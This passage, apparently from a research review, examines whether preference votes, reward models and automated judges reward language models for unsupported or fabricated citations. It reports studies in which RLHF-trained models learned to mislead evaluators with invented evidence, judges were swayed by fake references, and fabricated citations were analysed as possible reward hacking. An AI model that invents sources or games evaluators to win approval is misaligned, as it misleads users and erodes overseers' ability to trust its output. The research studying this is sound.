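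Satisfaction may also depend little on whether the references are accurate. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tested several chat systems with users, who hovered over or clicked references less than 25 percent of the time on every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for hovers and 12 percent for clicks. Satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen. The systems differed in many other ways, so this does not show that accuracy had no effect, but users who seldom looked at the references had little chance to reward accurate ones.

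## Preference votes and automated judges: what is rewarded

A preference vote compares two complete answers, so it doesn't show whether the citations or something else, such as length or accuracy, decided the choice.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people rate how useful the answers from four AI search systems seemed and check whether each cited page supported the sentence citing it. About 75 percent of the citations supported their sentences, and the systems whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the systems with accurate citations often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their sentences easy to support but less relevant to the question. The pattern therefore may not mean that people reward bad citations, and with only four systems,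 it could also be a coincidence.

### Adding citations to the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers can partly separate the features of an answer by adding them to the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap in scores into a chance of winning. Each AI system gets a score, *s*, for its overall strength, and each feature gets a coefficient, β. With one feature, the model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + βz))

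where *z* is how far answer A exceeds answer B on that feature. Researchers usually measure *z* in standard deviations, so a value of 1 is roughly a typical difference between two answers in the data. If the two systems are equally strong and answer A is one standard deviation ahead, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−β).

A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature won more often. The feature didn't necessarily cause the wins, since it may be correlated with something else that voters liked.

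### More than 12,000 votes from the public

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to votes from a public website. Between March and May 2025, visitors asked their own questions and saw answers from two unnamed AI systems side by side, with citations they could click. They could then choose the better answer, call a tie or reject both. The site collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models.

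The researchers also checked how well the citations supported the answers in about 800 of the conversations. They had a language model split each answer into claims, compare each claim with the page it cited, and label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The "irrelevant" label included loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source, so it roughly means "unsupported".

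| One standard deviation more of | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two rows come from the 800 labelled conversations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of citations may influence them.

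These figures don't measure the effect of one more citation. If a typical pair of answers differed by two citations, each would add about 2.6 percentage points to the chance of winning, but if it differed by ten, each would add half a point. The model also gives every extra citation equal weight, but Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between answers with one citation and answers with five.

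The similar coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations could mislead for the same reason. If answers typically differed by four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, each irrelevant citation would seem to raise the score by 0.14, twice the 0.07 for each supporting one.

Eight hundred conversations are also too few to show that the effects are equal. With that many votes, each coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.1. The effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in supporting citations could therefore be 0.2 larger or smaller than that of the same increase in irrelevant citations. The data better support the weaker claim that irrelevant citations did not noticeably count against an answer.

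Length is a more serious problem. Longer answers won more often, and they have room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues do not say that they adjusted the citation coefficients for length. Length alone could produce the coefficient of 0.209 if the differences in length and in citation count had a correlation of about 0.63, which is high but not implausible.

Extra citations can also be a by-product of better research. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9 percent of its contests on average when it used a large amount of search material and 57.6 percent when it used a medium amount. With more material, it wrote longer answers and cited more sources, so voters may have liked the research rather than the citations. Models that reasoned before answering generally did well even though they cited fewer sources than similar models that did not reason first, so voters were not simply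 choosing the answer with the most citations.

Some voters may have looked at where the citations led. After adjusting for the number of citations, the researchers found that answers citing technical sites, blogs and social media did slightly better and answers citing Wikipedia slightly worse. They read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or too old for a question about recent events. But voters could have noticed that an answer was out of date without looking at its source.

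One comparison came close to testing the effect of citations directly. On a related site for general questions, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to the same model without it, and hid the citations so they would not influence votes. The version with search won 143 times and lost 156 times, with 245 ties. On the search site, where citations were visible, the version without search was compared to a range of systems with search, and won 90 times and lost 126 times. Visible citations may have helped the systems with search, but the questions and opponents also differed. To isolate the effect, a site would have to hide the citations from a random half of its voters.

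The votes were noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the original voter 68 percent of the time, excluding ties. Some disagreement is natural, because only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted.

### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to scientific questions were less likely to win a vote when they had more citations. The data included 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where 102 researchers compared answers from 23 models. In each of these, both answers had citations and there was a clear winner. Another 169 comparisons came from ResearchQA, a dataset with 31 PhD-level annotators. Annotators in both datasets had access to the cited sources.

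Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with a standard formula for the spread of a set:

diversity = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites five papers once each has a diversity of 2.3, and citing each of them twice does not change that. An answer that cites ten papers once each has a diversity of 3.3, and one that cites a single paper ten times has a diversity of zero.

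The next table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when one feature increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
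| Citations that do not match the reference list | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

In SciArena, when two answers drew on the same spread of sources, researchers tended to prefer the one that cited them fewer times. The effects are small, and the effect of source diversity is barely significant.

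The evidence for the larger effects in ResearchQA is much weaker. With only 169 comparisons, the true penalty for extra citations could be anywhere from almost nothing to 13 points. All the comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If annotators preferred one of them for reasons that Hou and colleagues did not measure, that preference could appear in the results as an effect of citations or answer length.

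Annotators marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, such as an answer that cited [7] when its list stopped at six, or one that listed a source it never cited. This was reasonable, but they could see the mismatch without opening any of the sources.

### Why the two sets of votes disagree

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the two analyses defining "more citations" differently. The SciArena analysis holds citation diversity constant, so more citations usually means citing the same papers again. Miroyan and colleagues did not adjust for diversity, so answers with more citations in their data probably cited more sources too. Adding a new source to a SciArena answer would raise both the number of citations and their diversity, and the two effects would partly cancel.

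The systems also got their sources differently. Both models in each SciArena comparison received the same retrieved papers, so a researcher would have been wrong to take extra citations as a sign of a wider search. The systems in Search Arena did their own searching, so a visitor could reasonably draw that conclusion from a long list of sources.

Whether each analysis adjusted for length could also explain part of the disagreement. The adjustment mattered little in SciArena, where length had no significant effect. But in ResearchQA, length had such a strong effect that leaving it out could have completely hidden the penalty for extra citations. By a rough calculation, a correlation of only 0.3 between the differences in length and in citation count would be enough to hide it. If the Search Arena coefficients aren't adjusted for length, they could be positive even if voters were indifferent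 to citations or mildly disliked them.

Expertise is another plausible reason. A researcher may recognize that the fourth citation adds nothing to the first three, while a member of the public may see it as further support. The format may also have contributed. SciArena answers cite papers by author and year, so a sentence with four citations is tiresome to read, whereas bracketed numbers take up little room. But ResearchQA answers commonly used numbers, and ResearchQA's annotators still seemed to prefer fewer citations, which is some evidence against this explanation.

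Visitors to Search Arena could click the citations too, so access to sources explains less than one might expect. The researchers may have opened more of them, but Hou and colleagues did not measure this, or whether the cited papers supported the claims. Their results therefore neither contradict the finding that irrelevant citations went unpunished in Search Arena nor show that researchers would have noticed if the Marlow Bay review reported a fall in collisions on only one street.

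Clearer instructions might change how people vote. Hou and colleagues point out that many preference studies let annotators decide what makes an answer better, and that even experts can judge citations lazily. They recommend giving annotators specific guidance on citations, along with tools that show the relevant passages. We can't tell from the existing votes how much this would help, because the datasets differ in too many other ways.

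The disagreement matters for training because a reward model learns to reproduce the choices in its data. A reward model trained on the Search Arena votes would probably learn to give higher scores to answers with more citations, while one trained on the SciArena votes would learn to lower scores slightly for repeated citations. The claim that citations raise approval is too general, because the effect seems to depend on who is voting and what else the citations indicate. Neither set of votes gives much reason to expect a reward model to learn to value *supported* citations, although training a preference model only on surface features of citations would test more directly what a model can learn from such data.

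### Where people want citations

In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) studied which sentences people think need a citation. They collected Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged with a problem, such as vagueness or bias, and sorted them into eight categories. Then 402 people chose which of two sentences from different categories should have a citation. Removing broken sentences left 2,596 pairs.

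People most wanted citations for medical claims, which they chose over each of the other categories 57 to 76 percent of the time. They also tended to choose sentences that were hard to understand over vague ones, perhaps because they hoped a source would make the meaning clearer.

Eleven language models chose from the same pairs of sentences. The best model matched people's choices on 63 percent of the pairs, and the smallest did no better than chance. The table shows how often people and some of the models chose each of three kinds of sentence.

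| Kind of sentence | People | Models that differed most | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" by an editor | 59% | 75% (Llama 70B) | 69% | 70% |
| Contains a number | 62% | 48% (Mistral Small) | 62% | 61% |
| Contains a person's name | 52% | 41% (Llama 70B) | 49% | 51% |

Most models were therefore more likely than people to cite the sentences that editors had tagged, and less likely to cite numbers and names. Ando and Harada attribute the preference for tagged sentences to training data, which probably included many of them because the tag is common on Wikipedia. They treat this preference as a bias to correct, but the tags come from fairly experienced editors, so a model that follows them may be applying a better standard than the people who took part.

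The low agreement is also hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair. If two people would often have disagreed about the same pair, no model could score much higher than 63 percent.

Ando and Harada trained five models on about half of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Agreement with people's choices rose by 9 to 12 percent of its original level in three models and fell slightly in the other two. Training on preferences can therefore change a model's judgments about where citations belong. The participants never saw any sources, so a model could learn to put citations where people want them without learning to support the claims. Medical claims and statistics are also where unsupported citations could do a lot of harm.

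### Judges that cannot open the sources

Paying researchers to compare long answers is expensive, so developers often use automated judges instead. Such a judge is usually given only the question and the two answers. With only that input, it can flag a source whose title doesn't fit a claim, but it can't check whether the source's text supports the claim.

Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs that the human annotators had judged. Only Skywork had been trained specifically as a judge. The table gives the change in the chance of winning on SciArena, in percentage points per standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that were not significant.

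| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |

All four judges rewarded diverse citations about three or four times as strongly as the researchers did, although they could not see any of the sources. They differed on the number of citations. Skywork penalized extra citations heavily, so a developer who used it to steer training might get a system that cites very sparingly, while Gemma would have little effect on the number. The researchers' instructions to ignore length barely affected the judges' preference for it, changing at most 3 percent of their decisions.

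On ResearchQA, none of the automated judges significantly penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, while human annotators penalized them by about 10 points. The mismatch is visible in the answer itself, so the judges' lack of access to sources is only part of the problem.

To see what judges do notice, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the rest of the answer alone. They made four kinds of change:

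- They replaced the publication years with years in the future.
- They replaced the years with incorrect years in the past.
- They shuffled the words in each title.
- They swapped the web addresses, so that the titles no longer matched their links.

Changing years and titles reduced the judges' preference for the altered answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the addresses reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the judges. Of these changes, a swapped address most resembles an unsupported citation in a real product. In the Marlow Bay example, the reference would still give the title of the council's road safety review, but the link would open the report on burglary.

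The judges also reacted less to future years than to incorrect past ones, even though a paper from the future can't exist. Something other than the error may have affected them, such as how old the sources appeared to be. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the validity of the citations affected the verdicts. The tests do show that a judge's verdict can depend on how a reference list looks and hardly at all on where its links go.

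Earlier experiments had tested whether invented references could sway a judge. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) took 150 pairs of answers and had a language model invent a plausible source and add it to one answer in each pair. They recorded how often each of six judges kept its original decision. Judges sometimes decide differently when given the same pair twice, so the researchers also measured how often this happened.

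| Judge | Same decision after a repeat | Same decision after a fake citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 66% | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 79% | 14 points |
| Qwen2 | 90% | 78% | 13 points |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 80% | 9 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 92% | 87% | 5 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 85% | 1 point |

The fake citations clearly affected ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2, but with only 150 pairs, the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues call the effect *authority bias* and describe one judge openly favouring an answer because of its invented source. But their measure counts every changed decision, including any in which the fake citation made an answer look worse. Invented web addresses had less influence than invented books and quotations, so the effect may be weaker for the links that chatbots usually provide.

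If judges defer to references, a developer could raise a system's scores by adding references to everything. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this on a benchmark with GPT-4o mini as the automated judge. In one version, they added genuine references on the general subject of the question to the end of each answer. In the other, they chose five to seven references to fit what GPT-4 had written about the same question and spread them through the answer in a formal academic style. The two versions lowered the score by 49 and 48 percent, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

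These results can both be right. A single plausible source may make an answer seem better founded, while a list of references may look like padding, especially on a benchmark with many programming questions, where people rarely expect academic citations. The judge also had instructions to value conciseness. The failure of these tricks shows that crude padding can hurt an answer's score, but a system in training could try many subtler ways of citing and keep those that scored well.

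A judge that penalizes padding may still give little weight to accuracy. In another test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each answer from a different model. This cut the score by 13 percent, much less than the references did, while a sarcastic tone cut it by 96 percent. When they had four judges rate separate qualities of an answer, the rating for style matched the overall score almost perfectly.

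Developers could give judges access to the cited documents, as Hou and colleagues recommend. Without that access, judges can encourage citations that look appropriate, but they have little basis for rewarding ones that represent their sources accurately.

### How models respond to a citation in a prompt

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tests how models respond when a user's prompt contains a claim with a citation attached. The model responds to a single claim, whereas a judge compares two answers. The paper's benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half of the claims are true and half are false, and each kind appears with both real and fabricated citations. An automated judge then decided whether each response contained a factual error.

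Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by between 3 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22 (Llama 3.1 8B). Larger or more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation than on true claims with a fabricated one, although Khurana and colleagues describe the latter as the worst condition for every model.

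They interpret the errors on true claims as failures under "authority pressure". But a model that deferred to authority should accept a true claim more readily when it comes with a citation. For some of the models, the results for false claims suggest instead that citations made them more suspicious of whatever they were reading. Fabricated citations led Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to reject more true claims and also more false ones, which reduced their errors on false claims by 7 to 14 points. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which suspicion can't explain.

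Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so some suspicion would have been reasonable. The prestige of the source seemed to make little difference, since an invented article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the name of the source was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models.

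If the same bias against citations carried over to judging, some automated judges would mark answers down for having citations, which might help to explain why padding failed with GPT-4o mini. AuthorityBench did not test this, and a model may treat citations differently when it compares two answers than when it assesses a single claim in a prompt.

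## Training studies: does optimising for approval produce unsupported citations?

Preference votes record what people choose, and training studies can show what a model learns from those choices. The closest studies each cover only part of the question.

### The first systems trained to cite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, open pages and quote passages, which became the references for its answer. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between two answers. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score from the reward model. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time.

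The people comparing the answers could read the quoted passages and were instructed to value trustworthy support. Even so, Nakano and colleagues warned that the procedure rewards a model for picking references that people find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this when WebGPT accepted the assumptions built into questions. They added that a more capable model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward it for doing so. They did not test directly whether WebGPT made fewer unsupported statements than GPT-3, because the people they paid found subtle ones hard to spot.

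A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) showed that optimising for approval can improve citations. DeepMind's system, GopherCite, backed each answer with one quotation, which software forced to match the source word for word. Raters marked whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true, then chose the answer they preferred.

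Without the reward model, 50 percent of the system's answers to short factual questions were both plausible and supported. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, this rose to 80 percent. On questions that needed an explanation, the same method raised the figure from 36 to 58 percent, and a version that also used reinforcement learning reached 67 percent.

The raters saw the evidence beside the claim and were told to compare the two, so checking took little effort. But neither they nor the reward model received the rest of the document. A quotation reporting a 30 percent fall in collisions in Marlow Bay would have passed even if the next sentence limited the result to one street. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule out cherry-picked quotations.

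They also tested GopherCite on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59 percent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22 percent true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

### When approval rose and accuracy did not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the opposite of what GopherCite might suggest. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for tuning against a reward model. They trained a small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

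Training raised approval by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with a reward model built for the task, and from 47 to 70 percent with one built from general chatbot votes. In the first case, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 59 percent, which is worse than random guessing. An experiment with computer programs had a similar result.

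Some of the trained model's arguments relied on invented evidence. In one, it produced long quotations with economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator accepted the wrong answer because the statistics seemed to support it. The model also invented evidence before this training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Wen and colleagues' study shows that the invented evidence became more convincing, but they did not count how often the model invented it, so the study does not show whether this became more common.

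The researchers also trained a version using a reward for correct answers. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Both research groups trained models on human judgments, but GopherCite's raters had to read one short quotation, while Wen's evaluators had to search thousands of words in three minutes. This difference in effort may explain the opposite results, though the models and tasks also differed. The explanation is consistent with the checking game, in which harder checks allow more unsupported answers.

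### From base model to chatbot

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined citations more directly, using models that others had already trained. The study, which Naboulsi preregistered, began with twelve versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They came from three families, two called Tülu 3 and one called OLMo 2. Each family included a version from four points in training:

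- The *base* model had only been through pretraining.
- The *fine-tuned* model had also learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).
- The *preference-tuned* model had then learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- The *final* model had been through the last stage of post-training.

None of them could search the web. They answered 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. One third of the questions asked for well-known works, another third for obscure works with 2 to 49 citations each, and the rest for works that did not exist. Naboulsi confirmed that these did not exist by searching several databases for similar titles.

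The study counted an answer as containing a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and counted an answer with no citations as clean. It therefore measures only fabricated citations, not real sources that fail to support a claim. An automated judge with web access was supposed to label those sources too, but it never used the label.

The table gives Naboulsi's rates for all the questions and prompts together. The third line for each family is calculated from those rates and leaves out answers whose only citations could not be verified either way.

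| | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 13B** | | | | |
| Answers that cite | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Citing answers with a fabrication | 64% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| **Tülu 3 8B** | | | | |
| Answers that cite | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Citing answers with a fabrication | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
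| **Tülu 3 70B** | | | | |
| Answers that cite | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| Citing answers with a fabrication | 49% | 43% | 48% | 48% |

Fabrication rose steeply after post-training in every family, but mostly because the models cited more often. In OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabrication after post-training as before. In the smaller Tülu 3 it became more likely, partly because answers with citations contained more of them. The comparison with base models is rough, since they rarely cited anything and may have done so on different questions from the post-trained models.

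Preference tuning is the stage closest to training on approval. It raised the share of answers that cite by about 18 to 21 percentage points, and the share of all answers with a fabricated citation by 12 to 16 points. Among the answers that cite, the share with a fabricated citation rose by only 3 to 6 points. Those answers also had more citations on average, up from about 1.4 to 1.7, which is enough to explain the increase. Preference tuning therefore seems to have made these models cite more without making each citation less reliable, though readers would still see more fabricated ones.

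### Asking for sources

Naboulsi gave each model every question in four versions. The first was the question alone. The second asked for at least two academic citations in a standard format. The third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth, a control for length, asked for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs and did not mention sources.

In the post-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 34 to 74 percent (39.5 percentage points). In the three base models, it lowered the share from 9 to 1 percent (8.3 points). The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the difference was large in all three subject areas.

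Length does not explain the increase. The post-trained models had a fabrication rate of 45 percent when the prompt asked for a long answer, 28 points lower than when it asked for citations.

Part of the increase comes from how Naboulsi counted, though. If each citation had a one-in-three chance of being fabricated, 33 percent of answers with one citation would contain a fabrication, compared with 56 percent of answers with two. A prompt that demands two citations can therefore raise this rate without making any citation less reliable.

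The next table combines base and post-trained models and shows the percentage of answers with a fabrication.

| Question asks for | Question alone | Citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| An obscure work | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| A work that does not exist | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

Asking for citations had the largest effect on questions about well-known works. Perhaps the models could name the work but had to invent a second one because they were asked for two. When the work did not exist, asking for a long answer led to more fabrication than asking for citations did, so the comparison with the length control does not support the hypothesis in every case.

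Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to see whether an evaluator who never checks sources would favour the post-trained answers. The model used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and publications looked. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers, then used it to compare answers from OLMo 2's base and final models. It scored the final model's answer higher 86 percent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 percent, with nearly all the pairs tied, so the higher scores came from having more citations.

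This preference model used no human votes, so it shows what such an evaluator would reward rather than what people reward. The votes on search answers and scientific answers showed that people do not always prefer more citations.

### Results that count against the hypothesis

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure works. Models can't easily recall either obscure works or nonexistent ones, Naboulsi reasoned, so a difference between the two would point to incentives rather than ability. But fabrication did not rise significantly faster for obscure works than for well-known ones. With each stage of training, the odds of a fabrication rose 1.09 times as fast for obscure works (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

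With twelve models instead of the 23 originally planned, the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had specified. Naboulsi then added three models from the original plan, under a rule fixed before collecting their answers, which raised the chance to 83 percent. The estimate moved slightly in the wrong direction, to 0.93.

This prediction failed, but that may not weaken the argument about approval much. An annotator who never checks citations would reward an invented one whether the real work was famous, obscure or nonexistent. The argument depends on fabrication rising where real citations are harder to produce, but it doesn't clearly imply how the rise should differ between stages or kinds of question.

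The timing is a more serious problem, because most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In that stage, a model learns to imitate example answers, and nobody compares the answers it produces. Approval might have played an indirect part if earlier chatbots wrote the examples or if people selected examples they liked. Naboulsi's data can't show whether either happened.

The base models are also a weak comparison. They seldom cited anything, even when a prompt asked for citations, so their low fabrication rate is not evidence that they cite more accurately. One of the three added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the post-trained models. Its fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 percent when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi does not know why. With all fifteen models included, the rate in post-trained models still rose from 35 to 75 percent,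 but the gap between the two groups' changes narrowed from 47.8 to 41.5 points.

The size of these effects also depends on an imperfect measurement. Naboulsi first planned to accept any citation that a database search confirmed, but a check of 20 found 8 fabricated. The judge then re-examined 6,852 of them. Without this correction, the rate in post-trained models rises from 32 to 57 percent instead of from 34 to 74, and the gap is 33.5 points. The judge also made mistakes. It called real citations fabricated more often than it missed fabricated ones, and its verdicts became harsher partway through the study. Naboulsi found little sign that this distorted the main comparisons. However, Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels used to test the judge.

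The study included no frontier models, and retrieval would probably change the results. A model that can search is probably less likely to invent a title, though it can still attach a real page that doesn't support its claim or ignore what it retrieves. Most importantly, Naboulsi never varied the reward. The study compares stages of training that differ in many ways, so it can't show that approval caused the rise. Naboulsi's answer to whether fabricated citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

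### Other explanations

Naboulsi considers instruction-following the most obvious alternative explanation. Post-trained models follow instructions, so a model that cannot look anything up will invent sources when told to give two. When the prompt instead allowed uncertainty, the same models' rate of fabrication about nonexistent works fell from 55 to 14 percent. Even the prompt with no added instruction was a request for a particular work, so it does not show how often the models would cite without being asked.

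Approval and instruction-following are hard to separate because annotators like answers that follow instructions. If someone asks for two sources, an answer with two invented ones may seem to follow the instruction better than an honest statement that none were found. Training could then reward fabrication even if annotators didn't especially like citations.

A model can fabricate before anyone has rewarded it, because it learns by imitating text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should sometimes produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions, and mentions invented article titles as an example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only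 once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The details of an obscure paper are similar, since a model can't work out the correct year or journal from how references usually look.

Naboulsi's data fit this explanation fairly well. Between 44 and 64 percent of the base models' citing answers already contained a fabrication, so post-training may have made a rare behaviour common. Imitation could also explain much of the early rise, because supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples to copy, including some that cite works it has little information about.

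But the models' internal activity may contain more information about their citations than their answers show. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the smaller final Tülu 3 model. Given one real and one fabricated citation from questions that weren't in its training data, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This suggests that training could teach a model to leave out many fabricated citations even without search, though it doesn't mean that the model knew, in any ordinary sense, which citations were fabricated. The frequency of fabricated citations may therefore depend on what training rewards as well as on what the model can recall.

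Kalai and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess was more than 75 percent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing.

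This explanation holds even if citations impress no one. When graders check only the final answer, a model that must name a source is not penalised for inventing one. The two explanations overlap, however. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats benchmarks and reward models as parts of the same problem, because both can penalise a model for declining to answer and reward confident detail.

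One of Naboulsi's results supports this explanation only weakly. The last stage of the Tülu 3 recipe rewards answers that a program can check, which is close to right-or-wrong scoring, yet fabrication hardly changed during that stage. The tasks were mostly things like mathematics problems, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if developers scored questions about sources the same way. Khan and Bhuyan likewise found that rewarding correct answers barely changed citing behaviour. Preference training doesn't always make models less truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

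Models may also learn to cite while using search tools and keep doing so when the tools are gone. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. In each of four pairs, the newer model produced more fabricated references per answer. The fabricated share of references rose from 10 to 20 percent for DeepSeek and from 5 to 14 percent for Kimi, but it stayed level for one Qwen pair and fell from 22 to 15 percent for the other. The researchers suggest that developers had rewarded the newer models for basing claims on retrieved sources. If so, a reward for proper sourcing could work well when a model has a search tool but lead to fabrication when it doesn't.

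They did not test this idea, and it probably doesn't explain Naboulsi's results, since the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 recipes did not centre on search. These explanations can also all be true. A model may learn from ordinary text to invent references, learn from example answers to provide them, and provide more of them after preference tuning. So far, the evidence that optimising for approval affects citations is strongest for the number of citations and weakest for the reliability of each one.

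### An experiment that varies the reward

To separate the explanations, researchers could take one fine-tuned model with web search and train several copies on the same pairs of answers, changing only what the raters saw and were told. One group of raters would see the answers with the citations removed. A second would see the citations but have no access to the sources. A third would see the relevant passages, with enough context to judge them, and say whether they supported the claims. A fourth would have the same information as the second, but be told to give credit when an answer admits that the model found no good source.

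The researchers would then test every copy on new questions, with and without a request for citations, and have people check the sources. They would need to report the number of citations separately from the share that support their claims, because a model can cite more without citing less accurately.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Approval of unchecked citations | The copy whose raters saw citations without sources has a lower supported share than the copy whose raters saw no citations |
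| Instruction-following | The copies fail about equally often, mainly when the prompt asks for citations |
| Imitation | The copies fail about as often as the model they started from |
| Rewarded guessing | Giving credit for admitting that there is no good source reduces failures |

The comparison between the first two groups matters most. If hiding citations from the raters made no difference to the model's later citations, the raters' approval of how citations look could not be the cause. The third group would show how much the citations improve when people can check them easily.

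Two studies have already used parts of this design. Wen and colleagues trained one version of their model on human judgments and another on correctness. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compares seven open-weight models before further training, after ordinary preference training, and after preference training that also takes factual accuracy into account. Neither study measured whether citations supported the claims they were attached to.

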